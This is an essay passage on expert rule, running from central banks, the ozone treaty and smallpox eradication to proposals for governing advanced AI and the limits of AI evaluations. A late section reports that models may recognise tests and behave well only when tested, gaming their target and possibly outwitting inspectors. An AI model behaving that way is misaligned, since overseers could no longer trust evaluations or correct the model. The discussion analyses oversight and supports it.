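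American courts are still deciding how far the law protects the country's central bankers. Governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, serve for 14 years unless the president removes them "for cause". In August 2025, President Trump, who wanted lower interest rates, tried to fire Governor Lisa Cook, alleging that she had committed mortgage fraud before joining the board, which she denies. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that she could stay while she contested her removal, because Trump had not given her proper notice and a hearing. The court declined to define "cause" fully (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*, 2026). On the same day, it struck down similar protection at the Federal Trade Commission, which left the Federal Reserve as the only agency that clearly still has it. The law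 professor Kathryn Judge thought this made the bank's independence less robust than before (quoted in Rugaber, *What the Supreme Court's ruling in the Cook case means*, 2026).

So far the Federal Reserve has kept its independence in practice. In September it raised interest rates under Kevin Warsh, the chairman Trump had appointed that year (Rugaber, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*, 2026). In October, Trump set up a committee of three of his own officials to hear the charges against Cook. In November her lawyers called it a façade and said she would not attend (ABC News, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026).

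Elected politicians should be able to hold a central bank to account. Eijffinger and de Haan (2026) argue in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability* that this should include both openness and penalties for missing its objectives. But the charges against Cook concern her mortgages, so removing her over them would not make the bank more accountable for inflation.

### A treaty that expected to be wrong

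In 1987, governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were then common in refrigerators and spray cans and were destroying the ozone layer. Governments could not be sure that half was enough, because atmospheric scientists had not predicted the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which a British team had reported in 1985. So the treaty provided for experts to review the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years.

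The governments kept the power to decide. They can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the richer and the developing countries. The result binds even the countries that voted against it. To add a new chemical, they need an amendment that each country must ratify. In 1990, based on the experts' findings, they replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought the date forward to 1996. They also set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs.

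Much of the technical advice came from engineers in the industries that used CFCs. They had a conflict of interest, but they also knew things that outsiders did not. Electronics engineers, for example, found that they could clean circuit boards without CFCs or avoid cleaning them altogether. Chemical companies also had a reason to reveal good substitutes, because they could expect to sell them. Soviet factory managers had lacked this kind of incentive, since they could expect a higher target if they revealed spare capacity.

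The scientists could also check what governments reported by measuring the air. In 2018, air samples showed that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Using data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

Scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066. In one simulation without any controls, two thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. That comparison probably overstates the treaty's effect, because some countries would have acted anyway. The United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. The treaty also had an easier task than most, since a few companies made most of the CFCs and substitutes turned out to be affordable.

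### Counting cases instead of vaccinations

The World Health Organization (WHO) began its intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967. Earlier campaigns had measured progress by the number of vaccinations, and India gave a huge number of vaccinations without stopping the disease. Vaccinators could reach their targets by vaccinating the same schoolchildren again, while people who were harder to find went unvaccinated.

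The new smallpox programme counted cases. In Nigeria in late 1966, the American doctor William Foege did not have enough vaccine for everyone, so he found each outbreak and vaccinated the people around it. This stopped the disease even where many people remained unprotected. When health workers searched villages in northern India in October 1973, they found about 10,000 cases that the usual reports had missed. The programme later offered rewards for reporting cases, which gave people a reason to reveal bad news.

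WHO could not give orders to governments. In 1974, with smallpox cases rising in the Indian state of Bihar, the health minister wanted to return to vaccinating everybody. According to Foege, a local doctor objected that when a house is on fire, villagers pour water on that house and not on all the others. The minister allowed the existing strategy one more month, and cases began to fall. India had its last case in May 1975.

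The historian Paul Greenough has documented how some of the campaign's teams in South Asia broke into houses at night and vaccinated people by force. Most people would probably say that ending a disease that had killed about two million people a year was worth a great deal, but those who resisted had not consented, and the programme might have succeeded with less force.

The success against smallpox depended on the nature of the disease as well as on good organisation. WHO began trying to eradicate malaria in 1955 and gave up the goal in 1969. The malaria campaign also had a clear aim and plenty of expertise, but mosquitoes became resistant to insecticide and many infected people had no symptoms. Smallpox was easier to eradicate because it had no animal host, caused a visible rash, and could be prevented with one dose of a heat-stable vaccine.

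### Experts as forecasters

None of these successes required anyone to know the distant future. Central bankers are often poor forecasters. In March 2021, the typical Federal Reserve official expected inflation of 2.4 per cent that year, but it exceeded 5 per cent. Officials could still raise interest rates when they saw their mistake, though they waited a year to do so.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of experts' foresight. Starting in the 1980s, he asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics to make forecasts, and by 2003 he had collected more than 82,000 forecasts. Most questions had three possible answers, such as whether a country's growth would rise, fall or stay about the same, and the experts gave each a probability. On average they did about as well as someone who gives all three answers the same probability, and worse than simple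 rules such as assuming that recent trends will continue. About 15 per cent of the events they called impossible happened. Specialists did no better in their own fields than well-read outsiders.

Experts who drew on many ideas and changed their minds easily, whom Tetlock called "foxes", made more accurate forecasts than "hedgehogs", who explained everything with one big theory. Famous experts tended to do worse than obscure ones.

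From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament that scored people by the square of their error. Someone who gives an event an 80 per cent chance loses 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led a team of thousands of volunteers that won easily. About an hour of training in probability made people noticeably more accurate, and so did working in groups. The best 2 per cent, the "superforecasters", mostly stayed good from year to year, so they were not just lucky.

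But most of the tournament's questions had an answer within a year. In Tetlock's earlier study, accuracy fell towards chance at about five years. A later analysis of his forecasts for up to 25 years ahead found that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not which borders would change. Long-range expertise therefore exists for some subjects, but skill at a related task is not enough to establish it, and an excellent reactor engineer may be unable to predict electricity demand twenty years ahead.

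### James Scott's recipe for disaster

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott, not to be confused with the Technocrats' leader, asked why so many plans to improve people's lives had ended terribly. He thought the worst disasters combined four things:

1. Officials simplify society so that they can count and control it, for example with standard surnames, land registers or straight roads.
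2. They have enormous confidence that science can redesign society, which he called high modernism.
3. An authoritarian state is willing to force the design on people.
4. Society is too weak to resist, often after a war or revolution.

James Scott's opening example is German forestry. Foresters who wanted timber cleared mixed woods and planted rows of a single species. The first generation of trees grew very well, but the second often did much worse because the foresters had removed the undergrowth and wildlife that kept the soil healthy. Scott argued that planners make the same mistake with people when they ignore practical local knowledge, which he called *mētis*. His examples include Soviet collective farms and a Tanzanian campaign in the 1970s that moved at least five million people into planned villages.

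The economist Brad DeLong thought James Scott had largely rediscovered Hayek's argument about local knowledge without wanting to admit it. The anthropologist Fernando Coronil complained that Scott had said too little about the damage done by markets, although Scott did write that large companies simplify the world too. Another anthropologist, Tania Li, doubted that "the state" was a single planner, since charities, scientists and donors also design schemes.

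Another objection to James Scott's argument is that he studied disasters, so he could not tell how often the same simplifications do good. Smallpox eradication workers numbered houses and listed everyone inside, which is the kind of simplification he described. The smallpox campaign does not refute his theory, because he accepted that governments need such records to provide welfare, and he predicted disaster only when four conditions occur together. But it does suggest that the last two, an authoritarian state and a civil society too weak to resist it, matter most. New York's fire models also simplified the city badly, but they did not cause starvation, and residents could sue.

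### "What makes you boss?"

The philosopher David Estlund argued in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that even if experts would make better decisions, that would not entitle them to rule. His reply to the expert is, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) gives the example of someone who is much better with money than a friend who spends impulsively. Even very good advice would not give that person the right to take over the friend's bank account.

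Estlund granted that some people know more about politics than others, but he thought any way of picking them out would be open to reasonable objection. If only graduates could vote, for example, they might share prejudices that nobody had noticed, and the harm from those prejudices could outweigh the benefits of their education.

Jason Brennan made the opposite case in *Against Democracy* (2016). He argued that citizens could rightly object to an ignorant electorate, just as a defendant could object to jurors who had ignored the evidence. He also thought a majority needs an answer to "what makes you boss?", since it forces its choices on everyone else. One of his proposals would let everyone vote and take a short test of political knowledge. Statisticians would then estimate how the same population would have voted if everyone had scored full marks.

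This would reduce the problem of unrepresentative graduates, but whoever wrote the test and chose the statistical model would have a good deal of power. Brennan has a strong argument that democracy is not always fair to the people it governs, but much less evidence that his alternatives would govern better, because no modern country has tried them.

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, dealt with the narrower question of when a democracy may give power to officials whom voters cannot remove. In *Unelected Power* (2018), he argued that expertise is not a good enough reason, because ministers can hire experts as advisers. An agency needs independence only when politicians cannot otherwise keep a promise that the public wants them to keep, as with inflation. Even then, he would allow it only if:

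- the legislature can state a clear goal, and the public's preferences about it are fairly stable
- the agency's tools are likely to work
- the agency does not have to make big choices about values or about who gains and who loses
- legislators and the public can see whether it is succeeding.

Central banks only partly meet Tucker's third condition. When the Bank of England bought government bonds after the financial crisis, it raised the price of shares and other assets. By its own estimate in 2012, the richest 5 per cent of households held 40 per cent of such assets. The Bank argued that most people would have been worse off without the purchases, which is probably true. But voters may expect ministers to answer for choosing a policy that mainly makes the rich richer.

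### What the successes had in common

Four conditions separate the three successes fairly well from the failures.

1. **People largely agree on the goal, and outsiders can measure it.** Almost nobody wanted smallpox to survive. New York's planners, by contrast, had to choose between equal travel times and equal risk from fire.
2. **Mistakes show up while there is still time to correct them.** Governments tightened the limits on CFCs within three years. China's population planners worked with forecasts for a century ahead.
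3. **The experts can check what people tell them.** They had air samples and house searches, whereas Gosplan relied on reports from factories that gained by misleading it.
4. **A political authority can take the power back, but has to do so openly and give reasons.** This makes the delegation revocable while protecting experts from patron dependence. Stalin could have an engineer shot without a trial, and nobody outside the Technocrats' Continental Control could have dismissed it.

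French nuclear power fits this list badly. In March 1974, after the oil shock, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer's government announced a rapid reactor-building programme, which engineers at the state electricity company had long wanted. Parliament did not vote on it. Reactors took about six years to build, so mistakes were slow to appear, and the company's demand forecasts helped justify the orders. Those forecasts were too high, and by the late 1980s France had more reactors than it needed.

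The programme was still a success by most measures. Nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from about 8 per cent in 1974 to about 75 per cent in 1990, with very low carbon emissions and no accident on the scale of Chernobyl. The engineers built many copies of a few designs, so they learned from each one. They were also lucky that France could easily sell its surplus electricity to its neighbours. But France has no permanent store yet for its most dangerous waste, so part of the result will not be known for a long time.

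## Proposals to put the AI transition in expert hands

The engineers who planned France's reactors worked for a state company, but the best-known companies building advanced AI are private. OpenAI and Anthropic have each given some control over their business to people who are supposed to consider everyone's interests. Other people want a public laboratory or an international agency to replace or supervise such companies, or want to ban the development of advanced AI. These plans differ in who counts as an expert, what the experts may decide, who can remove them and when their authority ends.

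### Trustees inside the companies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and know about AI safety, national security, public policy or social enterprise. Expertise here therefore covers much more than technical knowledge. A special share lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board, which is four of the seven directors according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). The company's founders hold another special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors.

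The trustees do not have to choose AI experts as directors. In October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) listed the trust's choices as Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft. The trust's fourth seat was empty, so its choices made up only half of the six directors instead of a majority. If those three had disagreed with the other three, the rules at the time would have let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break the tie.

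Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, although the founders helped choose the first trustees. The arrangement has no announced end date. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

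It is unclear whether the trust could stop the release of a particular model. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report carried by Bilanz shortly before the filing, describes the trust as able to block important decisions under unpublished rules. But the law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for the company to defer to its board on whether to release a model.

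OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he returned four days later after staff and investors revolted. Since October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has owned 26 per cent of a commercial company and had the power to appoint and remove all its directors. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, the campaigner Bracy (2026) points out that a special class of share would preserve this power even if the Foundation sold its whole stake.

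The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power over the technology. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, it can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Normally, an internal group assesses each model's risks, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

The committee's chair, the machine-learning researcher Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation in September 2026, can observe the company's board but not vote on it. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the company, they are the only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who do not also help direct the business. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that the heads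 of the banks Nubank and BNY joined the boards in July. Their banking experience should help OpenAI sell shares but does not qualify them to judge whether a model is dangerous.

### One big laboratory

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for a shared public project. Twelve European countries founded it in the 1950s. Each member has one vote on the council, which appoints the director-general. The founding treaty rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public.

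People have used the phrase "CERN for AI" since at least 2017, but for very different plans. The most ambitious was the *Multinational AGI Consortium*, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The consortium would be the only body in the world allowed to develop the most advanced systems, and its member governments would enforce a ban on everyone else. It could not follow CERN's rule of publishing its results, because readers could try to copy a dangerous model.

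No government has adopted that plan. In February 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen used the comparison with CERN to promote a €20 billion fund for very large computing centres. That November, the Commission launched a pilot institute called RAISE, which helps scientists get computing power, data and funding. These projects make it easier for researchers to use AI but give them no authority over the companies that build it.

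In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AI, a national programme to reach AGI before China. The government would give long-term contracts to leading AI and computing companies, whose engineers would make up most of the experts. The commission did not explain who would control the finished system. In the original Manhattan Project, an army general was in charge, and scientists had little say in how the government used the bomb.

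Three critics, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, replied in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China would respond, and could sabotage the project or start its own. President Trump compared his Genesis Mission of November 2025 to the Manhattan Project, but the mission aims to speed up scientific research with AI and government data, and it left the leading AI companies in private hands. Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, wants a much closer union of technology companies and the state, and The Brooklyn Rail notes that he too cites the Manhattan Project as a precedent.

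### Licences and inspectors

In May 2023, Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect the most powerful AI systems, require audits and restrict their use. The same month, Altman asked the US Senate for a national agency that could grant and revoke licences to develop AI above a certain level of capability. Congress did not create one. In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be disastrous.

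The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, published a much stricter draft treaty in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a monitored facility. The treaty would control chips much as the Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have controlled uranium, since both are scarce and easier to monitor than intentions.

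The two limits work together. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically uses perhaps 40 per cent of that, so sixteen of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Someone cheating with a legal number of chips could not reach that total quickly. But the limits would have to fall as researchers found ways to train the same model with less computing. The treaty would therefore also restrict some research, which is much harder to inspect than a building full of chips.

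Technical staff would set and check such limits, while member governments would appoint the people in charge. The restrictions would last until the members were convinced that development could continue safely. The United Nations has so far chosen something much weaker. In August 2025, its General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 members, who serve three-year terms and write reports on AI but cannot inspect anything.

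### A ban with two conditions

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory stopped.

In the institute's statement of October 2025, signatories called for an open-ended ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence could be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, were among the first to sign.

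Because both conditions must hold, scientists could keep the ban in force by disagreeing, but they could not lift it alone. The public could also veto lifting it. In this respect, the statement gives experts less power than a trust or laboratory that could decide to go ahead.

The statement is a few lines long and is not a working plan. It does not define who would count as a scientist or how large a majority would make a consensus. If 80 out of 100 specialists thought a design was safe and 20 thought it might kill everyone, governments would still have to decide whether that was enough. They would also have to decide whether to test public support by referendum, act of parliament or opinion poll. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the institute published with the statement, 64 per cent said either that nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that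 nobody should ever build it.

A society that had made AI safe would still have to decide what to do with it. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that humanity should first protect itself from extinction and then spend a long time working out what kind of future would be best, before doing anything irreversible. He and fellow philosopher William MacAskill call this period the "long reflection". Moral philosophers would play an important part, but Ord also wanted knowledge from many other fields and an open public conversation. Nobody would appoint the participants, and the period would end when people were confident enough to act.

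The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that a long reflection would require something like a powerful world government to stop everybody from making irreversible choices, and that such a government might never give up its power. MacAskill himself wrote in 2022 that a long reflection was unlikely to happen, and treated it as an ideal that societies could approach by keeping their options open and letting different ways of life compete.

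### Advice and outside checks

Governments at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for a shared assessment of the evidence on AI risks. The result was the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts. More than 30 countries and several international organisations nominated people to an advisory panel, but the writers had the final say over the text. They describe what AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work, but they make no policy recommendations, and governments can ignore the findings.

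Bengio's support for the superintelligence ban does not disqualify him as chair. He signed the statement as an individual, and readers can check the report's claims against its sources.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, now wants governments to agree on some rules. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, he called for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would negotiate when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would have four parts:

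- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham said "elected governments serving the public" must shape the future of AI, so the experts would check companies on the governments' behalf. He offered other countries the help of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and is due to publish proposals for international standards. Burnham did not say who would choose the independent experts, or whether they could stop a company that refused to fix a problem.

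### Asking the public

*How AI Fails Us*, a 2021 paper by Divya Siddarth, Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, warned that the dominant approach to AI tended to concentrate power and decisions in an "engineering elite". Siddarth later co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, which worked with Anthropic in 2023 to let about 1,000 Americans write rules for a chatbot. The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them.

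The organisers used software called Polis, which sorts people into groups with similar voting patterns and looks for statements that all the groups support. It scores each statement by multiplying the shares of each group that agree with it. Suppose one group has 800 people and another has 200. A statement that 95 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second support has 80 per cent support overall, but scores only 0.19. A statement that 75 per cent of each group supports has less support overall but scores 0.56. This protects the smaller group from the larger one, although whoever chooses the scoring method and the cut-off still influences the result.

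About half of the ideas in the public's rules matched those Anthropic already used. A small model trained on the public's version showed less social bias than one trained on the company's, and did equally well at language and mathematics. Anthropic later adopted a principle from the experiment about respecting people with disabilities, but in January 2026 it published a much longer set of rules written by its own staff. In August 2025, OpenAI also compared its rules with the opinions of more than 1,000 people around the world and made some changes, but like Anthropic, it treated the public's views as advice and made the final decisions itself.

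In *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) make a more general case for participation. They point out that no established science can determine which goal a society should optimise for, and that discussion can produce solutions nobody had at the start. However, Sharoff, a contributor to the handbook, observes that deliberation favours people who already know the right vocabulary and style of argument. AI could help others express their experience, but it could also introduce bias or false information.

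### Laws and resilience

Legislatures can also regulate AI as they regulate medicines and aircraft. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", and requires its developer to test it, secure it and report serious incidents. A panel of independent scientists can warn the European Commission about a dangerous model. The Commission selects the panel's members and decides whether to restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

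California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict AI safety bill in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. A year later, he signed a milder law based partly on their report. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, and protects employees who reveal dangers. Developers do not need permission to release a model. Legislators can change the law if it proves too weak or too strict, but that may take years, and the law does not bind developers that stay out of California.

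Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) propose a different priority in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to become much more capable and to transform society, but at a pace set mainly by how quickly people and organisations can change. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compared AI to electricity and the internet.

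Kapoor and colleagues criticise two common attitudes. Many heads of AI companies think superintelligence will remove every obstacle, and some of the industry's fiercest critics focus on slowing AI down because they assume the same. Other people treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them. In medicine, for example, the first group expects AI to cure nearly all diseases soon, while the second answers that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to make the trials faster without making them less safe.

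Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. For example, a company that sells DNA can screen its orders for dangerous viruses, which helps no matter which AI model a terrorist has used. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that limiting AI to a few trusted groups will be enough. They also want early warning of AI that can improve itself, and plan regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In the first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers.

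Many hospitals, regulators, companies and local governments would carry out such reforms, so nobody would have to choose a single group of experts. The main objection to relying on resilience is that if one uncontrolled AI system could kill everyone, society would not get a chance to recover and learn from the disaster. Kapoor and colleagues include alignment, the effort to make AI do what people intend, among their defences. They disagree with supporters of a ban mainly about how likely such a system is and whether restricting who builds AI could prevent it.

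### Are technology executives the new Technocrats?

Some writers see today's technology executives as heirs of Howard Scott's movement. The Brooklyn Rail describes a belief common to both, that technology drives history and elected politicians get in its way. It cites the investor Peter Thiel, who wrote in 2009 that he no longer thought freedom and democracy were compatible, and the blogger Curtis Yarvin, who wants a monarch to run the state as a chief executive runs a company. Executives also promise abundance, as the Technocrats did. Elon Musk expects machines to do most work and everyone to receive a "universal high income".

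Musk also has a family connection to the movement through his grandfather Joshua Haldeman, a chiropractor who was a prominent Technocrat in Canada in the 1930s and 1940s. The security scholar Townley thinks Musk is therefore probably aware of the movement, and Musk's 2019 joke about building a "Martian Technocracy" suggests that he is. But Haldeman later left the movement and moved to South Africa, and he died when Musk was two. His politics are poor evidence of what Musk believes, and most of the other executives have no such relative.

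Townley also compares the Technocrats' plan to unite North America, from Greenland to the Panama Canal, with Trump's talk of absorbing Canada, and the Technocrats' dislike of politicians with Musk's cuts to the civil service in 2025. The second comparison is rather weak, because Musk said he was defending the people's rule against the bureaucracy, whereas the Technocrats wanted appointed officials to run everything.

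The two groups disagree most about ownership. The Technocrats wanted to abolish both money and private ownership of industry. Musk and Thiel are among the richest owners in the world, and The Brooklyn Rail concedes that people like them want to save and steer capitalism rather than replace it. Veblen would have counted them among the people his engineers were supposed to remove. He would have seen Thiel's praise of monopoly as a defence of what he called sabotage, because a monopolist can hold back output to keep prices high.

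Scott claimed authority for engineers because of what they knew, but chief executives hold power because shareholders or founders' votes put them there, whether or not they understand the technology, so their control is not technocracy in the strict sense. Executives also disagree with one another about politics. In 2023, Altman asked the government to license his own industry, while the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto attacking people who wanted to slow technology down.

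The comparison therefore works for some ideas, especially impatience with democracy and confidence in central direction, but not for the economic programme. Unlike the Technocrats, today's executives have factories, money and government contracts with which to carry out their plans.

### The designs side by side

| Design | Who counts as an expert | What they may decide | Who appoints and removes them | When their authority ends |
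|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | People with knowledge of AI safety, security, policy or social enterprise | Who fills four of seven board seats | Trustees elect their successors | One-year terms; founders and employees together can overrule the trust |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Directors of the Foundation, led by an AI researcher | Whether to halt a release | The Foundation's board | No fixed date |
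| CERN for AI, strongest version | Scientists at one international laboratory | How to develop the most advanced AI | Member governments | No fixed date |
| AI Manhattan Project | Mostly company engineers | How to reach AGI first | The US government and its contractors | When the government ends the programme |
| International agency | Inspectors and technical staff | Whether developers are obeying the limits | Member governments | When members agree that development is safe |
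| Superintelligence ban | Scientists, not further defined | Whether superintelligence can be safe, but not whether to build it | Nobody named | When scientists agree and the public supports it |
| International AI Safety Report | More than 100 researchers | Only what the report contains | The chair chooses writers; governments nominate advisers | With each edition |
| Long reflection | Philosophers and many others | What future to aim for, together with the public | Nobody | When people are confident enough to act |
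| Manchester Compact | Independent safety experts | Whether developers are managing risks | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |
| Public deliberation | Ordinary people, with organisers who choose the method | So far, only what to recommend | Companies or organisers recruit them | When the exercise ends |
| Legislation | Advisers and regulators' staff | Whatever the law delegates to them | Governments and regulators | When legislators change the law |
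| Reform and resilience | Specialists in many institutions | How to adapt their own institutions | Each institution | No single date |

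## Which historical failures could recur with AI

The trustees, inspectors and legislators in these plans need to know which AI systems are dangerous. American commanders in Vietnam measured progress by counting enemy dead, and the reported totals rose whether or not the war was going well. AI companies have had trouble with their measures too, mostly because models have become too capable for the tests.

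### Tests that models outgrow

SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, used to be a standard test of AI programming. *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI decided in February that the test had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not find an upper limit to what the model could do. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) warned that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

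In February, Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. Most of its tests had become too easy to reveal the model's limits, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious faults in the survey. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest probability staff could choose was "<50%", so even if all 16 had chosen it, their estimates could have been anywhere from zero to just under half.

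Five people at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had misunderstood the question or changed their minds, although one never answered it directly. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but Anthropic had contacted only the people whose answers were worrying. The American advisers who graded Vietnamese hamlets also had a stake in the result. METR agreed that the risk from the model was very low, but it based this on its own tests and months of public use, and did not think Anthropic's evidence was enough.

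In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reached a similar verdict on the company's next report. The three METR researchers agreed that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophe from models acting against their developers' intentions. They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough, and that reason will weaken as models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

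The best reason to expect better measurement this time is that researchers can examine a model much more closely than Gosplan could examine a factory manager. They can copy the model, repeat a test thousands of times with small changes, and read the reasoning it writes down. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their internal models' reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). However, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaved well only during tests would be gaming its target, and unlike a factory manager, it might soon be cleverer than its inspectors.

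### Forecasts that erred in both directions

Howard Scott's unemployment forecast for 1934 was wrong by many millions, and forecasts about AI differ by decades. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. But in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation puts AI that can fully take over its own improvement less than a year away.

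These are different events, and AI could probably automate its own research before it outperformed the best lawyers and accountants. Even so, a government would prepare very differently for 2027 than for 2050. The answers also depend on how the question is worded. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, notes that the median date for human-level AI in one earlier survey ranged from the mid-2050s to the late 2060s for this reason.

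The Technocrats and China's population planners exaggerated the changes ahead, but some AI forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Mowshowitz reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, though his figure and METR's may not measure quite the same thing.

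A fast trend can still slow down. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Outsiders cannot properly check this finding because Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Scott also asked the public to accept a forecast based on charts it had not seen, but METR is independent of Anthropic, saw the evidence and disclosed the redactions.

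Governments could write rules that take effect when a model passes a certain test, whether that happens in 2027 or 2047, so they may not need to know the date in advance. This is an advantage over a five-year plan, but it requires tests that still work when that time comes.

### Experts and the people who can overrule them

The Soviet state employed almost all the country's engineers and could shoot those who disagreed with it. AI researchers are much freer, but they and the people who supervise them still depend on others for money, computers and information.

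OpenAI's board used its legal power to fire Sam Altman in November 2023. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. The board reinstated Altman, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. They had never explained their reasons in detail, so the staff may have been right to object. But a board that loses control of its company after using its main power, firing the chief executive, cannot easily use that power again.

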